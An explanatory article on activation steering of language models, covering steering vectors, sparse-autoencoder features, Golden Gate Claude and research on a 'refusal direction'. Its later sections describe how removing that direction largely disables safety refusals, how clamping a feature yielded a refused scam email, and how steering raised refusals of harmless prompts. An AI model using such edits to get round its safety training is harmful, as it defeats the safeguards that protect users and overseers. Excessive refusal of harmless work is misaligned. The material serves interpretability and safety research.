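# Activation steering: how adding a direction changes a language model's behaviour, and why it works only within a narrow range

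## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally as it produces text, without changing the user's prompt or retraining the model. At a chosen point in the computation, code adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's own, which shifts the output, for example towards a topic or towards refusing a request. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot released in May 2024 that kept bringing up the San Francisco bridge. Other researchers have used the same kind of edit to switch off a model's refusals and to make its answers more truthful. Researchers have repeatedly found that the method has a limited working range, because adding too little has no visible effect and adding too much ruins the text.

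### Inside a language model

A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the conversation so far into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This design is called a transformer.

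Steering relies on how a model's layers pass on their results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. If we treat those numbers as coordinates, the activation is a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length.

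Whatever a layer or an experimenter adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector inserted at layer 13 is summed with the model's own results, and layer 14 receives that sum with no separate channel to distinguish the two.

### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts, such as honesty, as directions in the space of its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example from word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". If two concepts have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present to the degrees x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus further terms for whatever else is present. Steering turns up the first concept by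 adding more of W₁.

"Toy Models of Superposition" gives a reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Most of a neural network's computation consists of linear functions, which work naturally with directions. The paper also argues that a model can store many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where one active concept makes others look slightly active too.

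*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because language models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but it is hard to see what could refute it, since a counterexample shows only that one particular concept is not a direction. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on games of Othello, a linear classifier scored between 62 and 75 per cent when it used the activations to identify stones as white or black. When the researchers redefined the stones as "mine" and "yours", the score rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a concept is a direction tied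 to a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset.

They also distinguish between information being present in the activations and the model using it. A classifier that reads a concept off the activations shows only that the information is present. Steering experiments test whether the model uses it by pushing the activations along the direction and observing the output, so they also provide evidence on the hypothesis. The mathematical derivations cover only a model's final layer, but experimenters mostly find that steering works best in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch.

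### Finding a direction

The usual recipe is difference in means, which *Selective Steering* (2026) describes as the most established way to build a steering vector. It takes two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts the average activations at the chosen layer:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

If the averages are (5, 4) and (3, 4), the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0). The second coordinate is the same in both averages, so it cancels.

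In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the two sets of prompts as alike as they could. They used questions with two answers, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. One copy of each question ends with the letter of the consenting answer, and the other ends with the letter of the refusing answer. They recorded the activation at that letter in each copy, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many questions. The close matching matters because any other systematic difference between the two sets also ends up in the vector.

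A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without such pairs. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, which is how they identified one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The label describes when the feature is active, but it may be a poor guide to what happens when someone turns the feature up. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), turning up a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias also raised the model's score for age bias.

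### Adding, clamping and removing

With a direction in hand, the basic edit is activation addition:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the left. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses the layer and the tokens at which to make the edit.

Two common alternatives are clamping, which sets the amount of the concept to a fixed value whatever it was before, and removal, which sets it to zero. In a toy example where activations have two numbers and the direction is v = (1, 0), the first number measures the concept. The table shows what each operation does to the activation h = (3, 4) and to a second activation, (9, 4), in which the concept is already strong.

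| Operation | Rule | (3, 4) becomes | (9, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 2 | h + 2v | (5, 4) | (11, 4) |
| Clamping to 10 | h + (10 − h·v)v | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
| Removing | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

When v has length 1, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. For an SAE feature, clamping sets the value that the SAE computes for the feature. Addition moves every activation by the same distance. Clamping moves the first activation by 7 and the second by 1, so the size of the change depends on how much of the concept was already present. Removal doesn't change an activation that has no component along v.

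Different groups use different names for these methods. Anthropic calls removal "projective steering" in its post. Neuronpedia is a public website where anyone can steer open models, and its documentation, *Steering*, lists addition as the default. A second option multiplies only the part of the activation that lies along the vector, so a strength of 0 removes that part, and a third option caps it.

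### Units of strength

The activation (3, 4) has a length of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Adding 2 along v moves it by 40 per cent of its length. The same addition moves the activation (30, 40), which is ten times as long, by only 4 per cent. In real models, the length of activations generally grows exponentially from the first layer to the last, as Panickssery and colleagues note, and it also differs between models. A fixed α can therefore be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives this as the reason for not using one.

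Most researchers therefore tie α to some natural scale, but they have picked different scales. For SAE features, they usually use multiples of the highest value the feature reached on a large sample of text, so a setting above 1 is higher than any value in that sample. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times, and a feature for errors in computer code to −5 times.

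*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* instead scales the added vector relative to the length of the activation, varying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At any layer of any model, α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation.

People who compute a steering vector by difference in means often express the steering strength, α, as a multiple of that vector. An α of 1 then moves an activation by about the distance between the two averages. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, then worked mostly with α values of −1 and 1, going up to 2 in some examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does the same and also gives the conversion to the previous scale. The relative strength is |α| × m / r, where m is the length of the rescaled vector and r is the average length of activations at that layer.

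These scales differ widely. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at the steered layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the difference-in-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, so a strength of 1 is roughly seven times as strong on one scale as on the other. Some sources give strengths without a unit. Neuronpedia's sample code uses 38.5 and 44, and Anthropic's post reports factors from −20 to 20. Strengths from different sources therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone.

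Comparing raw steering strengths can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) first steered models of the Qwen3 family with a fixed raw coefficient, and steering seemed to work steadily better as the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same coefficient amounted to between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's length, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. When they expressed strength as a fraction of length, and chose the layer and strength for each model on separate data, steering still worked at every size but the trend was no longer significant, though the data do not rule out a moderate one. The units were not the only possible explanation, since correcting either the fixed layer and strength or the way of scoring the output was also enough to remove the trend.

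### Early history

Work on word embeddings made vector arithmetic famous in 2013, and by 2016 researchers could make an image generator produce smiles by shifting its internal values along one direction. Early attempts to steer language models searched for a suitable vector by gradient descent, which was slow and had to be repeated for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided this search. They ran the model on the single words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a different prompt. The vector made GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of its usual insult. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions containing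 wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Steering could also make text less fluent. On another model, OPT, it cut the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the score for disfluent text from 8.9 to 13.8.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, and activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier surname) replaced the pair with hundreds of matched questions, a method they called contrastive activation addition. They tested it on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chatbot model, and on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility, which means a willingness to accept correction. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. The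 average probability of the sycophantic answer hardly changed, going from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector meant to raise it. In the same year, other groups published vectors for truthfulness and honesty.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt changes the text that the model reads. Fine-tuning trains the model on further examples to change its weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. Steering changes only the activations, and only while the edit is switched on. It requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot do it.

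Steering can be combined with prompting or fine-tuning. When Panickssery and colleagues instructed the larger Llama model to be corrigible, the probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Combining steering with fine-tuning was less predictable. After they trained the smaller model to refuse more, adding the refusal vector made it refuse less in free-form answers. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try hard to optimise the prompts or the training, so these figures don't show which method is best.

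Researchers give a steered model standard tests to find out what else steering changes. Two that recur in this literature are MMLU and TruthfulQA. MMLU measures general knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions.

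## How did Golden Gate Claude work?

Golden Gate Claude was Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized chatbot at the time, with one SAE feature held at a high value while the model ran. Anthropic put it on its website for 24 hours in May 2024, the same week it published "Scaling Monosemanticity", the paper that describes the method.

Anthropic's page for the demonstration gives three examples. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. The bridge also appeared in answers where it didn't fit. The software developer Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A recipe for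 chocolate-covered pretzels ended with instructions to let the bridge dry so that pedestrians could walk along it.

A presenter of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (2024) pointed out that a written instruction to act like the bridge would have produced similar answers. Anthropic did not add such an instruction or train the model further. It released the demo to show that its researchers had found where the model represents the bridge and could strengthen that representation.

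### Training the autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features.

An SAE processes an activation x in two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned numbers for feature i, and aᵢ is a learned offset. Taking the maximum with 0 means that a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

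x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + …)

The term |x − x̂|² penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The rest penalises the SAE for using features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The number λ, which the researchers set to 5, controls the trade-off between the two. Each fᵢ is multiplied by the length of its direction because the SAE could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

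The SAEs gave only a partial description of the model. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. Some concepts that the model could name had no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

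The loss does not measure whether a feature corresponds to a concept that a person would recognise, so the researchers had to work out what each feature represented after training, and then test their interpretations.

### Finding the bridge feature

To look for a concept, they ran a short prompt through the model and listed the features that were most active on a chosen word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE (34M/31164353 in the paper). Of the next four, one was active on the word "bridge" in several languages, one on phrases containing "Golden Gate", one on the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

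The researchers then tested whether the text was about the bridge whenever the feature was active, a property they call specificity. They collected about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active and had Claude 3 Opus score how well the feature's label fit each text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The text was nearly always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but it was sometimes about other bridges, monuments or San Francisco attractions when the feature was weakly active.

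Testing whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up is harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each one, 34M/31164353 had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

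This is good evidence for the label, but the researchers picked the feature as one of four with straightforward interpretations, and they warn that these four are not representative of the SAEs' features as a whole.

### Clamping one feature

The steering itself takes four steps, which the researchers applied at every token, in the user's message as well as in the reply:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the activation x.
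2. Run the SAE on x to get the reconstruction x̂, and record the error, x − x̂.
3. Replace the bridge feature's value with a fixed number c, leave every other feature alone, and rebuild the reconstruction.
4. Add the error back and pass the result to the next layer.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, the bridge feature's direction is d = (1, 0), and the highest value the feature ever reached is 2. On a text about pretzels, the activation vector x is (3, 4), the feature is at 0, and the SAE's reconstruction is (2.5, 4.2), so the error is (0.5, −0.2). Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum, or 20, changes the reconstruction to (22.5, 4.2). Adding the error back gives (23, 4), which differs from x only along the bridge direction. Without the error, the model would receive (22.5, 4.2), which includes the SAE's reconstruction mistakes as well as the change to the bridge feature.

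Since the error and the other features stay the same, the whole procedure reduces to one line:

x ← x + (c − f(x))d

As with any clamp, the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was, but at high settings this makes little difference. If c is 10 times the feature's maximum activation, the push is 10 times that maximum on text unrelated to the bridge and 9 times on text where the feature is already at its maximum. Golden Gate Claude was therefore close to a model with one fixed vector added at every token.

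### The strengths that worked

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its range on ordinary text to get interesting results. The strength needed varied by feature, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum on that text. The table lists some of their published examples.

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
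| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word on request |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" as a genius |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
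| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The model usually answers questions about its physical form by saying that it is an AI and has none. When the researchers asked with the feature clamped at the bridge setting, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", as quoted in Anthropic's summary of the research.

At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the output usually turned into nonsense, such as a single token repeated indefinitely. The paper gives no finer measurements between the useful settings and that point. These multiples don't carry over to other models. When someone later tried to build an Eiffel Tower version of a small open model, the text broke down at much lower multiples.

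A feature has to be set to 10 times its natural maximum to have a clear effect, and Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time. In a real passage about the bridge, the features for San Francisco, landmarks and the word "bridge" would also be active, and together they would move the activation much further than any one of them. A single feature would have to be turned up well past its maximum to make up for the missing ones. This explanation is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

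Related features have similar directions. The researchers found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio (a park at the southern end of the bridge) close to the bridge feature. A large push along the bridge feature's direction is therefore also a smaller push along theirs. This may be why the public demo's answers included so many other things from San Francisco. One answer listed its favourite food as cioppino, a local fish stew, to be eaten on the bridge.

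### How strong was the public demo?

Anthropic's page does not give the steering strength used in the version it released. The paper's figure of 10, which many accounts assume applies to the demo, comes from a laboratory example, and the paper does not mention the demo. The closest description comes from Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper. He told Hard Fork, without giving a number, that the team had turned the feature up far enough for the bridge to come up constantly, but not so far that the model would only repeat the word "bridge".

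By Batson's description, the demo's steering strength was between too weak and too strong, and users noticed that it was close to too strong. One user quoted in Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), a collection of reactions to the research, complains that the setting "breaks the model too much", because the model misread questions as well as changing the subject. The same user wanted a slider to adjust the strength.

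At this setting, the model could still recognise an error in its own output. In an answer about the Rwandan genocide, which the presenters discussed with Batson, it placed the genocide in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937 and then marked that statement as false. Batson attributes this to the model computing each new token from everything written so far, including its own mistakes. The clamp had put the Bay Area into the answer, but the rest of the network was intact and could still detect the error.

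### The code-error feature

A bridge is an easy case, because the model only has to mention it. Templeton and colleagues also used the smallest SAE to steer with a feature that was active on mistakes in computer code. The feature was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python program, and on the same misspelling in two other programming languages. It was also active on other errors, such as dividing by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence.

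They clamped this feature to 3 times its maximum and gave the model a correct program that adds two numbers. The model predicted that the program would fail and made up an error message. When they clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum and gave the model the misspelled program, it predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. When they also added a symbol to the end of the prompt marking the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the program with the spelling corrected. The researchers call this last result "somewhat delicate", since it depended on the details of the prompt.

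The SAE's encoder never gives a feature a negative value, so no text would produce −5. Setting the feature to −5 still had roughly the opposite effect of turning it up. This is better evidence that the direction is tied to a concept than the bridge example is. If the feature only made error messages more likely, we would not expect reversing it to repair the code.

### Comparison with vectors from one or two examples

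Getting a steering vector by training an SAE with millions of features takes a lot of computation, while difference in means needs only some contrasting prompts. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts. For each concept, they took the one or two positive examples that had been enough to find the SAE feature, along with matching negative examples. They subtracted the average last-token activations on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. They then added multiples of this vector to the model's activations, adjusting the strength by hand in steps as small as 0.1.

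In two of the seven cases, gender bias and agreement, the simple vector steered about as well as the feature. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), it did not usefully steer the model at any strength tested.

The comparison favours the features in two ways. The researchers chose the seven concepts because feature steering had already worked on them. They also limited the simple method to one or two examples, although Panickssery and colleagues were already using hundreds. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler methods may do as well or better with more examples. The question stayed open for years, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same clamping procedure, argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines.

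The researchers see the main value of an SAE in finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In one case, they asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. Among the features active just before the reply, they found one for internal conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. To build this vector by difference in means, they would first have had to guess that internal conflict was involved.

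### What the demonstration shows about cause

Clamping tests whether a feature causes a change in the output, whereas the specificity test only establishes a correlation. The prompt and the weights stay the same and only the feature's value changes, so the change in the output must come from the clamp. The researchers had chosen the feature's label by looking at texts where the feature was active. They then clamped the feature in conversations where it was inactive, and the output still matched the label. Batson compared clamping to stimulating a nerve to confirm that it controls the arm.

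A strong enough shock can move an arm in ways that the nerve never does by itself. Similarly, the bridge feature had to be set to 10 times its normal maximum, so the result shows that the direction can take over the model's answers, but not what the feature does at its usual values, such as when someone asks about San Francisco.

The paper's better evidence for that comes from removing features. The researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, which should end with "Sacramento", and set each active feature to zero in turn. The features that mattered most to the answer were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all at their natural strengths. But only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Across this and one other example, the correlation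 between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. The researchers describe the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked, but the low correlation is still a reason not to infer a feature's influence from the texts on which it is most active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar point about labels based on such texts.

The published examples also don't show how many of the 34 million features would steer the model as cleanly as the bridge, how often a given setting works across different prompts, or how much worse the steered model is at other tasks. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Mowshowitz quotes, had predicted before publication that the paper would include examples of a few hand-picked features being turned up and down, but no evidence that the technique beats existing tools. He considered himself vindicated.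 Mowshowitz replied that the paper was meant to test whether the technique works on a large model and what it can do, and that Casper was holding it to a standard meant for a finished tool. He added that Anthropic had published thousands of randomly chosen features. That sample helps to show whether features in general have clear meanings, but not how often they can steer the model.

The paper supports the claim that SAE features in a commercial model can control its output. Casper's objection doesn't weaken that claim, but it does count against treating Golden Gate Claude as evidence that feature steering is a practical way to control a chatbot. Anthropic later described the experiments as "qualitative", and that October it published a test of 29 features that measured their side effects.

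## What does the refusal direction control?

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that adding one vector could make a model refuse harmless requests, and that removing that vector's direction largely stopped its refusals. Later studies mostly confirm this, but they also show that other vectors can have the same effect and that models seem to represent whether a request is harmful along a different direction.

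*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It measured one behaviour, refusal, across these models on prompts that were not used to find the vectors, whereas the Golden Gate paper showed a few hand-picked features in one model.

### One vector for each model

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two means. They did this in every layer, at each of the fixed tokens that chat software places between the user's message and the reply, and each difference became a candidate vector. They then tested the candidates on further prompts, rejected any whose removal noticeably changed the answers to harmless requests, and kept one vector per model.

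To test whether the vector could cause a refusal, the researchers added it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. They added it at one layer, for every token, with α = 1, which moves a typical harmless activation to about where the harmful ones lie. Models that had rarely refused these instructions began to refuse them. Gemma 7B normally answers a question about yoga's physical benefits with a list that starts with flexibility and strength. With the vector added, it refused, saying yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused a request for a list of present continuous verbs, which it called "illegal and unethical".

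A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The researchers acknowledge that this test doesn't check whether the reply makes sense.

### Removal has a limit and addition does not

Arditi and colleagues also compared removing the direction with subtracting the vector (α = −1). Both edits reduced refusals by similar amounts, but subtraction damaged the models' other output more.

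Suppose, for example, that activations on harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction and those on harmless prompts average 2, so the vector from the harmless average to the harmful one has a length of 8. Subtracting this vector takes the harmful activations from 10 to 2, the harmless average, but it also takes the harmless activations from 2 to −6, a value that no ordinary prompt produces. Removing the activations' component along the direction instead takes both groups to 0.

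Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation h moves h by |h·v|. This distance is at most the length of h, and removing the direction a second time changes nothing. Adding a vector multiplied by α moves h by |α| times the vector's length, so a large enough α can move h outside the region that the model's activations normally occupy.

The researchers measured the damage by the models' loss on answers that each unmodified model had written to harmless instructions. Loss is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 0.19 without any edit, 0.21 with the direction removed and 0.50 with the vector subtracted. Subtraction roughly doubled the loss or raised it further in every model. The difference was less consistent on answers that the models had not written. On one such set, subtraction left the loss unchanged or slightly lower in four of the five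 Llama models.

Removing the refusal direction can do harm even when the size of the edit is limited. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to be usable in many models. Arditi and colleagues had rejected vectors with large side effects, but removing the ones they selected still lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Most other benchmark scores barely moved.

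Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise, but with the direction removed it offered reasons for the secrecy. Wollschläger and colleagues also found drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points in TruthfulQA scores across seven models, most of them newer. With vectors trained to leave harmless answers unchanged, the drops shrank to between 1.8 and 4.4 points, so the way researchers compute the vector accounts for only part of the loss.

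### Strengthening refusal with an SAE feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer by making it refuse more often. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model. To find candidate features, they took a single reply in which the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, and listed the features that were active on at least two of its tokens, which came to fewer than 100. They then clamped each feature to a high value on 250 sample prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently.

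The table shows what happened when they clamped this feature to 10 and to 12. These numbers are raw feature values, not the multiples of a maximum that Templeton and colleagues used.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA score | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
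| GSM8K score (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of prompts that includes many worded to trick a model into complying or refusing. Clamping greatly increased the share of unsafe prompts the model refused, but a clamp of 12 also removed about three quarters of its advantage over chance on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues checked the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions and found no refusals. The model attempted the questions but got them wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other.

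Clamping a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could lower the scores even further than clamping the refusal feature, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to making a model more cautious. Steering with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60 to 80 per cent while lowering MMLU from 68 to 59 per cent. By comparison, a written instruction telling Phi-3 Mini to consider safety raised its refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5 per cent, but its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

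O'Brien and colleagues do not explain how clamping causes the damage. Part of it may arise because clamping a refusal feature to a high value changes the activation most when the feature was off. The feature is presumably at or near 0 on a mathematics question, so the change is larger there than on a request the model was about to refuse anyway. Clamping therefore causes the most disturbance on prompts that need no steering. Removing the feature instead changes the activation most when the feature was strongly active.

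This comparison between the two studies is uncontrolled, since they used different models and different ways of finding a direction. But Arditi and colleagues also tested removal against subtraction with the same models and the same way of finding a direction, and removal did better there too.

### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues' experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they don't rule out that other directions would work as well. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

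Wollschläger and colleagues went looking for others. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and removing it left harmless answers alone. They then searched for groups of vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, such that every combination of the following form also controlled refusal:

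r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with no λ below 0)

The set of all such combinations is called a cone. With two vectors, it is a wedge like a slice of pie. The λs can't be negative because reversing a vector would reduce refusals instead of increasing them. They also can't be arbitrarily large, because the model degenerates when they are. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly.

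Two directions at right angles can still be part of one mechanism. When the researchers removed one such direction, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between had mixed the two. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test and still controlled refusal, though each additional one was less effective. The researchers had trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, so the search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal.

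In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 difference-in-means vectors for different reasons to refuse, such as hate speech, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. They compared the vectors using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are clearly different but have something in common.

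Adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, all 11 vectors pushed refusals above 90 per cent, both on prompts that the model should refuse and on harmless ones. We would expect similar results at a strength where the model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers report the same trade-off at weaker settings. In at least one exception, the vector for incomplete questions left Qwen 7B's refusal rate at about 50 per cent, where it had started.

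The vectors differed more in the content of the refusals they produced. The vector for requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human. The vector for incomplete questions made it express confusion briefly, and the safety vectors made it mention harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues traced the similarities to a core of SAE features that all the categories share. Further features are specific to particular topics and styles.

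Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect, leaving 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide between refusals that come from safety training and refusals of harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, by a model told to refuse everything. They steered each kind with one, two, three and five directions at a time, and counted a result as a success only if the text stayed coherent.

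One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and further directions added little. Different ways of computing that direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. Removing even five directions was not enough to control refusals under instruction. It had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen2.5 3B it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. Each removal in the Qwen model is bounded, but removing several directions at once can evidently still take out something the model needs. The study covers only these two small models.

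Evidence from other languages also points to one dominant direction for safety refusals. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a vector computed in one language covered by a model's safety training also works in others. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, extends the cone analysis to three models. The first direction of a cone separated harmful from harmless prompts best, and by the third direction the separation could be close to zero. In languages where the models' safety behaviour failed, even the first direction barely separated them.

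A single direction is enough to steer safety refusals, but it doesn't adequately describe how models represent refusal in general.

### Judging harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect on the model's behaviour, but they caution that its meaning is unclear. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two sets could reflect harm, refusal or a mixture.

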